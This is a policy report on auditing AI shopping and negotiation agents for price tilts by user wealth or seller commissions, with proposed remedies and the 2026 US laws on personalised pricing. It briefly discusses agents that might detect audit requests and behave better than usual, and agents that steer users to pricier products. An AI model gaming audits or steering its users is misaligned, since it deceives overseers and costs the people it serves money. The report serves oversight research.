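Simulation results are less reliable when the simulated people don't behave like real ones. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* cites *Simulated customers never walk away*, which compares simulated users with real purchases. If simulated shoppers buy at almost any price, the simulation will exaggerate how much sellers can charge. Results can also depend on the sample of scenarios, as Ning's did. Simulations are therefore better for finding out what might go wrong than for estimating how large the problem would be.

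### Scoring a negotiation against theory

Comparing two groups of users can't reveal a tilt that costs both groups the same amount. To detect one, an auditor needs a standard for what the deal should have been. Liang and Xu study negotiations between a retailer and a supplier in which each unit costs the supplier $30 and sells in the shop for $60, and average demand is either 80 or 40 units. Their standard, taken from game theory, is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the outcome when both sides respond as well as they can, given what they believe about each other, and revise those beliefs after each offer.

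Liang and Xu score efficiency, division and reliability separately. Efficiency is the fraction of the largest possible joint gain that the agents achieve. Division is the buyer's share of the gain they achieve. Reliability depends on how often an agent accepts a contract that loses money.

Suppose demand is high and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 units. The best order is 80 units, which gives an expected joint gain of $2,161. If the retailer pays $3,300 for those units, efficiency is 100% and the retailer gets 58% of the gain. If the agents agree on only 60 units, the joint gain falls to $1,795 and efficiency to 83%, however they divide the money. If the retailer pays less than $2,400 for 80 units, the supplier loses money and the contract fails on reliability.

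The separate scores matter because a model can score very well on efficiency and still divide the gain unevenly. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, they achieved 98.7% of the possible gain, and two copies of GPT-5.2 achieved 98.2%, so an audit of efficiency alone would have found almost no difference between the models. But the buyer got 91% of the gain with Qwen3-Max and 38% with GPT-5.2.

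The method is limited outside the laboratory because an auditor has to know both sides' costs and valuations, and each new type of deal needs its own theoretical solution. The benchmark gives most of the gain to the more patient side, so it isn't a standard of fairness. Liang and Xu expect the broad patterns to last, but say specific shares and rankings need recalibrating as companies update their models.

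For ordinary shopping, a simpler benchmark would be enough. The auditor could give the same request to a reference agent that earns no commission, then compare the two agents' total prices for the same item.

### What do the logs contain, and who has them?

Only transaction logs are likely to be large enough to reveal a gap of 0.1%. Uber's internal records, for example, were large enough for Cook and colleagues to explain the pay gap between male and female drivers. No operator or regulator seems to have published a comparable analysis of purchases by AI agents, although the data are beginning to accumulate. Stripe recorded $20 million of agent orders over the Black Friday weekend, which would be about 92,000 purchases at Forter's average of $218 an order. If those purchases were split evenly between richer and poorer users, they would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.4%.

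Outsiders have much less data. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) starts from 317 conversations in a database owned by Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers. Aiso's selection favours conversations relevant to business research, and some of the conversations end before the user decides anything. Even if all 317 had led to a purchase, researchers could not reliably detect a price gap smaller than about 6% from them.

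EU law may give outsiders access to some of the logs that could reveal a tilt. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function is now subject to independent audits and data-access duties, though these may not cover purchases made outside search.

Users can also obtain their own records and pool them, which is how Binns and colleagues studied Uber's pay. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no number to identify each trip, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their timestamps. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later, the fare field did not show what the passenger had paid, so the researchers had no data on Uber's share for that year.

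*FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers in the US. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which $7.44, or 30%, went to fees. With an average of about 1,700 rides per driver, the data are much more informative about these 45 people than about drivers in general.

Users of shopping agents in Britain and the EU could request their data in the same way. If their purchases were as closely related as in the household example, finding a 1% gap between two groups of equal size would take about 750 volunteers with 100 purchases each.

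### Knowing which agent made the deal

Logs are of little use unless they show that an agent made the purchase and which agent it was. Websites used to recognise automated visitors by their browser signatures or by requests too fast for a human. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes how these signals often fail now that agents can control an ordinary browser where the user is already logged in. The paper proposes that agents declare their identity, their purpose and who authorised them, and that platforms in return disclose how they treat agents. An auditor needs both disclosures because platforms sometimes secretly block agents or degrade their access, in which case the shop rather than the agent may be responsible for a bad price.

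An identifier names the agent. An activity log records what the agent did, including the options it saw and rejected, and monitoring means continually checking those logs for suspicious patterns. Identification has made visible progress, since Forter and Stripe both counted agent orders separately in November 2026 and so can recognise at least some agents. But a count of orders doesn't show what else the agent could have bought, and there is little sign yet of a common log that would let outsiders compare operators.

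Identifiers would also help shops charge more to customers without agents. An identifier that only an auditor could read would avoid this, but platforms could not then use it to tell authorised agents from malicious bots, which is what the paper proposes it for. As a compromise, agents might reveal their identity at checkout, after the shop has quoted a price.

### What could mislead an auditor?

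Shops and agents rarely record a customer's wealth, so auditors have to guess it from data such as a postcode. In the synthetic college applications that Nghiem and colleagues created, the income level of the applicant's postcode matched the applicant's own only half the time. Suppose real postcodes were equally unreliable, and prices rose evenly from the poorest fifth of users to the richest, with a 1% gap between those two groups. The gap between the poorest and richest postcodes would then be only 0.375%, and the auditor would need about 45,000 deals per group to detect it, instead of 6,300. A smaller panel of users who agreed to share their income could be more informative.

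A price gap may also have an innocent explanation. Comparing identical items rules out differences in quality, but delivery to a remote village may still cost more. This comparison also misses wealth-based steering, in which the agent recommends more expensive items to richer users. An operator could test for steering by hiding financial data from the agent in a small random share of requests. If rich users who then see cheaper options are just as satisfied and return no more of their purchases, the more expensive recommendations were probably not serving their preferences.

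Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Testing each at 0.25% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the number of deals needed per group from 6,300 to about 12,000. Priyanshu and colleagues used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the gaps a study reports. It suits a broad search for problems, where one false lead does little harm.

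Frequent model updates limit how small a gap an auditor can find. At 500 deals a day in each group, a 1% gap would take about two weeks to find and a 0.1% gap almost three and a half years, by which time the operator would have replaced the model, probably several times. Combining data from several versions gives a larger sample but can hide a tilt present in only one. Testing with matched requests is much faster, since an auditor can send a few hundred on the day of an update.

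However, an agent may recognise matched requests as a test and behave better than usual. Thirty-two users who are all called Alex and each have exactly ten emails in their inbox don't look much like real customers. There is no direct evidence that shopping agents treat test users differently, but an auditor can check by comparing the test results with logs from real users. If real users show a gap on identical items that test users don't, one possible reason is that the agent recognised the test.

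### A monitoring design

The following design is a synthesis of these methods and proposals. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the thresholds are illustrative. The operator would log the following for each purchase:

| Record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Model version, operator's instructions, and free or paid plan | Differences between agents |
| The user's request, including any price limit | Failures to follow instructions |
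| Options the agent saw, with total prices, and its choice | Steering |
| Personal data the agent opened | The cause of a gap between users |
| Any payment from the seller | A tilt towards sellers that pay |
| Requests that a shop blocked | Gaps caused by shops, not the agent |

Each month, an independent auditor would make four comparisons chosen in advance: richer users with poorer users, using a panel who have shared their income; free plans with paid plans; sellers that pay the operator with sellers that don't; and the agent's prices with a reference agent's prices for the same items. Only the last would catch a tilt that costs every user the same, like the cash holdings in Schwab's portfolios. To keep the chance of a false alarm at about 5% a month, the auditor would test each comparison at the 1.25% significance level. Finding a 1% gap would then take about 8,900 deals per group for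 the first three comparisons, or 280 pairs of prices for the last.

A statistically significant gap would trigger a review if it was at least 0.5% of the price or cost users more than $10 million a year. Without a minimum size, a large operator would face constant reviews, because with five million deals in each group even a gap of 0.04% would usually be significant. The dollar threshold covers gaps that are below 0.5% but affect many purchases. For example, a gap of 0.1% on $20 billion of purchases costs users $20 million.

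The review would begin with a matched-profile audit of the same model version. If the gap between richer and poorer users appeared there too, the agent would be responding to something in their profiles. If it didn't, the auditor would look at what people bought, how they instructed the agent and what the shops charged. False alarms would occur about once every 20 months, which is tolerable when the initial audit takes only a few hundred automated requests.

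Users would see their own records, including rejected options and any commission. The auditor would see logs without names. Binns and colleagues similarly replaced each driver's ID with a code that the driver or the campaign group could trace back but the researchers could not. A regulator would get the results, plus the logs behind any gap that triggered a review. The public would see the size of each gap, its margin of error and the number of deals. Shops would get no individual records, because they could use them to set personal prices. The operator wouldn't see the test profiles in advance, because it could then train the agent to pass.

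## What could be done about a tilt once it is found?

Operators could change the agent, markets could give people more equal agents, lawmakers could ban some practices, and governments could compensate the losers. The evidence is strongest for changing the agent, though it comes from simulations. Several American states and cities acted against personalised pricing in 2026, but their laws concern what sellers charge. They probably don't cover an agent that steers its own user towards more expensive products. Taxes and transfers could offset a tilt even if nobody knew its cause, but some of the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

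### Changing the agent

A price limit is the simplest remedy that researchers have tested. In the steering experiment, asking for a flight under $200 nearly closed the gap between rich and poor users for most of the more capable models. An agent could help people who don't know what a flight should cost by showing every user the range of prices and then asking for a limit. Researchers don't seem to have published a test of that version.

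A spending limit can backfire when the agent bargains, since buyer agents tend to accept any offer within their budget and sometimes reveal what it is. Putting the limit in the payment software would be safer, because the software could refuse any payment above $850 without revealing the limit to the agent. The agent might then waste time on deals that the software rejects, but it couldn't give the limit away.

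Hiding the user's financial data also worked in the experiment, but only because nothing else about the users was correlated with their wealth. Suppose an agent recommends a $400 flight when the data show that a user is rich, a $200 flight when they show that a user is poor, and a flight priced in between when the user's wealth is uncertain. Half of its users are rich. Senior jobs are held by 80% of rich users and 20% of poor ones, and expensive addresses are equally common in each group. Even without financial data, the agent can infer that a user with both has a 94% chance of being rich, assuming that job and address are otherwise unrelated. The average price gap between rich and poor users is still $106, down from $200. Hiding the job as well reduces it to $72.

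Closing the gap completely would require hiding everything that hints at wealth, including facts the agent needs. An agent could instead start with no personal data and ask for one item at a time, giving a reason for each. Unnecessary requests, such as asking for a tax return before booking a flight, would then be easy to notice.

Developers could also train an agent not to use wealth unless the user asks it to. They would send the model pairs of requests that differ only in wealth and add a penalty to its training score:

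λ × (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₚ)²

Here *p*ᵣ and *p*ₚ are the average prices recommended to the rich and the poor user, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty also appears untested on shopping agents. It might work, because the model can evidently ignore wealth: Claude Opus 4.8 mostly stopped steering when the user asked for the cheapest option.

But equal treatment could cost poorer users money. In the experiment, personal data led agents to recommend cheaper flights to poorer users, who would lose that saving if agents treated everyone as anonymous. Developers could instead penalise only recommendations that are more expensive than those an anonymous user would get. That would stop agents from steering rich users towards expensive flights and let poor users keep their cheaper ones. It would be the wrong fix for education, where poor students are harmed by being shown cheaper universities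 instead of better ones.

Finally, the agent could be required to tell the user when it passed over a cheaper option that met the request. The closest test of this is the sponsored-flight experiment, in which asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. An operator could show such a table by default, which would help people who don't know to ask. Without a threshold, however, the notices would appear so often that users would soon ignore them, since almost every recommendation from a catalogue of 200 flights passes over something cheaper.

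### A good agent for everyone

None of these changes would help someone whose agent is honest but not very capable. One remedy is a baseline agent that is free to everyone and funded by the public instead of by sellers' commissions. The case for it depends on Sharp and colleagues' hope that agents could replace expensive experts.

If an agent cost $50 a year to run, providing one to each of the 138 million American households would cost $6.9 billion a year. At $240 each, it would cost $33 billion. In the earlier example, a 1% tilt took $50 billion a year from shoppers, so removing the tilt entirely would save them more than the agents cost at either price. But the $50 billion is only a transfer, whereas running the agents uses up real resources.

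A single public agent would also have weaknesses that every seller could learn to exploit, and its mistakes would affect all its users at once. Accrediting several agents would reduce this risk. A baseline agent would do little to even out bargaining if richer people bought better ones. It would be most useful for protecting people from bad deals, because even mid-tier models almost never accept contracts that lose money.

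### Matching and mediation

Marketplaces could reduce the bargaining problem by matching agents of similar ability. In Liang and Xu's experiment, when GPT-5.2 faced GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the surplus varied by 17 percentage points depending on which side had the stronger model. When both sides had the same model, it varied by only 4 points.

Matching people whose agents are equally capable would be difficult because nobody can rank agents reliably across companies, and it wouldn't guarantee an equal split. If people with free agents could deal only with one another, they would also lose access to many sellers. A marketplace could avoid that by lending both sides the same model for the negotiation, though some people would still instruct it better than others.

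A single neutral mediator could replace the two agents. Each side would tell the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator would set a price halfway between the two limits. For the second-hand desk, with limits of $100 and $60, the price would be $80.

However, the buyer could claim a limit of $90 and pay $75. If the seller exaggerates too, some worthwhile deals fail. Suppose each side's true limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In the standard game-theory solution, the two sides agree only if the real surplus is at least $25, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no pricing rule can avoid such losses entirely without a subsidy, as long as both limits are private and either side can walk away.

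A mediator with access to people's finances might catch some of the lies. But splitting the surplus equally also means charging more to buyers who value the item more. A richer buyer willing to pay $140 for the same desk would pay $100. The mediator would therefore produce personalised prices even though it is neutral between buyer and seller.

### A duty of loyalty

In many settings, human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which means they must put the principal's interests first and may not keep secret commissions. An AI agent's operator can owe a legal duty even though the software can't, and an operator that advertises its agent as working for the user might find it hard to deny owing the user a duty of loyalty.

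A 2025 UK Supreme Court ruling shows how uncertain that is. The court decided that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commission from the lender owed those customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were pursuing their own sale. It still found one loan unfair under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was 55% of the cost of the credit. By analogy, a shop's own AI agent would probably owe the shopper only what ordinary consumer law requires.

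Legislators could create the duty directly. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", as doctors and lawyers are. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users. A ban on commissions that vary with the product an agent picks would be narrower and might be easier to enforce. Neither rule would help people whose agents are loyal but weak, or stop an agent from steering when it treats steering as good service.

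### The 2026 laws on personalised pricing

Three states enacted broad laws on personalised pricing in 2026, according to a comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) covers the cities. The table also includes New York State's bill, with its exemptions and penalties as described in ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All*.

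| Place | What it bans | Main exemptions | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Using personal data to raise food prices, at large food shops and delivery services | Promotions, loyalty schemes, prices offered in exchange for data with the customer's consent | Attorney general, after 45 days to fix the problem | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Custom retail prices based on personal data | Openly posted discounts, differences in cost | Attorney general | Starts 1 February 2027 |
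| New Jersey | Using personal data to vary prices of groceries and household goods | Open group discounts, loyalty schemes, differences in cost | Attorney general, or shoppers suing for triple their loss | Starts 1 August 2027 |
| New York City | Algorithms that use personal data to offer different prices for the same goods or services | Genuine discounts, some regulated activities | City fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council passed it 44–5 on 12 November 2026 |
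| New York State | Much the same as the city | Uniform discounts, ride fares based only on distance and time | $5,000, then $20,000 per violation, or the profits if greater | Passed in June 2026 |

Neither New York measure is fully in place. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) lists the city's bill as waiting for the mayor's signature, and the mayor has welcomed it. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the state's bill by 13 November, and its supporters fear she will weaken it if she does. For now, a 2025 state law only requires businesses to disclose such pricing. That law carries penalties of up to $1,000 per violation and survived a free-speech challenge from retailers, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

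Seattle's ban, which became law in October, stops grocers from using customers' personal data to set individual prices in shops and online. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* described the ban this way while it was still a proposal.

California's bill passed the Assembly in May and the Senate by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August, but failed because the Assembly didn't approve the Senate's changes by midnight (Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis vetoed a bill that covered wages as well as prices. The laws in the table don't cover what a platform pays its drivers.

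There is no federal ban, but the FTC has returned to the subject. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less.

New Jersey's law has the strongest enforcement on paper because shoppers can sue. But a 1% overcharge on the average household's groceries is $65 a year, or $195 in tripled damages, so few people would go to court alone. It is also unclear how a court would calculate the loss. If one shopper pays $4.50 for eggs and another pays $3.90, the first may have lost 60 cents, or only 30 if the shop would otherwise have charged everyone $4.20. An earlier version of the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) let the attorney general claim at least $50,000 per violation, which would have avoided the problem, but a committee removed that minimum.

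New York City's fines don't depend on the size of the loss. If a shop gains 50 cents from an illegal price, a $1,000 fine makes the violation unprofitable as long as the city catches more than one in 2,000. Whether the city can catch that many depends on access to the sort of records an auditor would need.

### Do these laws cover an agent that only ranks?

Rules on personalized pricing probably don't cover an agent that recommends different products to richer and poorer users. New Jersey forbids any pricing strategy that uses personal data and "determines or varies the sale price" of groceries. If an agent recommends $9 olive oil to a richer user and $5 olive oil to a poorer one, and each bottle's price is the same for everyone, the agent affects which oil each person buys but not the price of either. The law does mention prices that an algorithm has "recommended", but this refers to recommending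 a price to charge, not a product to buy. New York City's wording is clearer because it covers only different prices for the same goods or services.

A shop that may no longer charge two customers different prices for the same coffee could get around the bans by selling two nearly identical coffees at $9 and $7 and showing each customer a different one first. The FTC's study found that pricing companies already sell tools for changing the order of search results.

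Agents that bargain are a harder case. If a buyer's agent reveals that its user is rich and the seller's software then raises the price of the groceries, the seller has used personal data in a way that New Jersey's law probably forbids. Read literally, the same law might also forbid a discount that an agent wins by citing its user's tight budget, because it covers any automated system that uses personal data to vary prices, up or down, and exempts discounts only if their conditions are open and uniform. Maryland's law would allow the discount because it forbids only increases. No court has ruled on these questions, and New Jersey's ban isn't yet in force.

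EU law comes closer to covering an agent that ranks offers. Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell customers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. Services that let people search the offers of several sellers must also disclose paid placements and the main criteria behind their rankings. These rules should apply to many shopping agents, but an agent could comply by disclosing that it considers the user's profile, and still steer the user.

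Britain left the EU before the rule on personalised prices took effect, so it relies mainly on general consumer and data protection law. Its competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair practices, such as leaving out information that customers need. An undisclosed commission could count as one, but only if the omission was likely to change what people bought.

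### Is it illegal to treat poorer people worse?

A tilt based on wealth is usually legal, because discrimination law protects traits such as race, sex, religion and disability, but usually not wealth. Britain's Equality Act lists nine protected characteristics, and neither income nor class is one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions "property" and "social origin", but it mainly binds public authorities. American law has a few exceptions, such as a rule that lenders may not refuse credit because someone's income comes from public assistance.

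A tilt against poorer people may be unlawful if it falls mostly on a protected group. In Britain and the EU, this is indirect discrimination, and a company can defend it by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A delivery charge that reflects real costs would probably pass this test, but a markup on people who don't compare prices might not. American protection is patchier outside housing, credit and employment. The main federal law against racial discrimination in contracts requires proof of intent, which is very hard to establish when the algorithm was never given the customer's race.

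Maryland's new law goes a little further. It bars the food sellers it covers from using data that reveal a protected trait, even by implication, if doing so denies someone an advantage others get. That might cover using a postcode as a stand-in for race, but not for income.

### Would a ban end useful discounts?

Personalised prices are lower for many buyers, including most of the firms in the ZipRecruiter study, so a ban could raise prices for some poorer shoppers. Polis vetoed Colorado's bill for this reason, writing that it was too broad and could discourage discounts (Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026)). The Business Council of New York State (2026) warns that shoppers could lose "Just for You" grocery coupons, which it values at $20 to $50 a week. This is a lobby group's estimate, and $50 a week would be 40% of the average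 household's grocery bill.

Companies may also withdraw discounts that remain legal. Matt Henning of Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Instacart, told The American Prospect (*New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing*, 2026) that firms facing lawsuits over unclear rules would "err on the side of caution" and drop their loyalty programmes.

Supporters reply that the laws exempt genuine discounts. EPIC, a privacy group that testified for Colorado's bill, points to the bill's long list of exemptions in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026). Supporters of California's bill told KALW, in *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026), that companies could still offer discounts if they explained who qualified. Some supporters doubt that the discounts are real. A union official quoted by the Seattle Mayor's Office accuses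 grocers of using personal data to create "fake discounts", and New Jersey's exemption does not cover discounts from a fictitious price.

Both sides have a point. The exemptions protect a teacher's discount or a loyalty card, but not an unadvertised lower price that an algorithm offers to someone predicted not to buy otherwise. Poorer shoppers probably get many of these lower prices. An open discount could replace some of them. In the earlier online course example, personal prices of $95 and $35 left the two buyers with a combined gain of $10. If the company instead charged $80 and openly offered people on low incomes a $35 price, the buyers would gain $25. The company would make $75, which is less than the $90 it made from personal prices but more than the $60 it made from a single price of $80. New Jersey's law would probably allow the same approach for groceries, since it permits discounts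 for any broadly defined group. But people have to know about the discount and prove they qualify, and many who need it won't.

### Taxes and transfers

A government can also leave the agents unchanged and compensate people for their losses. In the earlier example, a 1% tilt towards firms cost the poorer half of American households $14.5 billion a year, or $210 each, which is less than governments routinely transfer.

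Existing taxes would recover part of the money automatically. If all $50 billion became taxable profit, the federal corporate tax of 21% would collect $10.5 billion. Shared equally among all households, that is $76 each, about a third of what a household in the poorer half lost. A government could cover the rest in several ways, which differ in cost and precision:

| Payment | Total paid | Who gets the wrong amount |
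|---|---|---|
| $210 to every household | $29 billion | Most of the richer half, and anyone with unusual spending |
| $210 to each household in the poorer half | $14.5 billion | Households that buy much more or less than average through agents |
| A refund of each user's measured loss | Up to $50 billion, from the firms that gained | Few people, if the records are good |

A payment based on income needs no audit of any agent, but it doesn't closely match what each household lost. A household in the poorer half that spends $40,000 a year through a tilted agent loses $400 and gets $210, while a neighbour who never uses one gets $210 despite losing nothing. Refunds match losses much more closely, but they require purchase records and agreement on what each price should have been. Schwab's settlement with the SEC worked roughly like a refund, and it came more than three years after the period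 it covered.

Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If raising each dollar costs the economy an extra 25 cents, funding the $14.5 billion payment would waste about $3.6 billion a year. Retraining an agent or showing a comparison table would almost certainly cost less, provided someone had found the cause of the tilt.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that income taxes are usually a better way to redistribute than legal rules. A rule that favours poorer people discourages earning just as a tax does, and it also distorts the activity it governs. This is a good argument against forcing shops to charge the rich more, but a weaker one against correcting a hidden tilt, because telling a shopper about a cheaper flight improves their choice rather than distorting it.

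Transfers would be most useful against many small tilts with no identifiable cause, or against wealth that builds up over decades, as in the yard-sale model. They do nothing for a student who never hears about a better university. They also leave a company that profits from a tilt with an incentive to keep it, so the government would have to keep paying each year, and pay more if the tilt grew.
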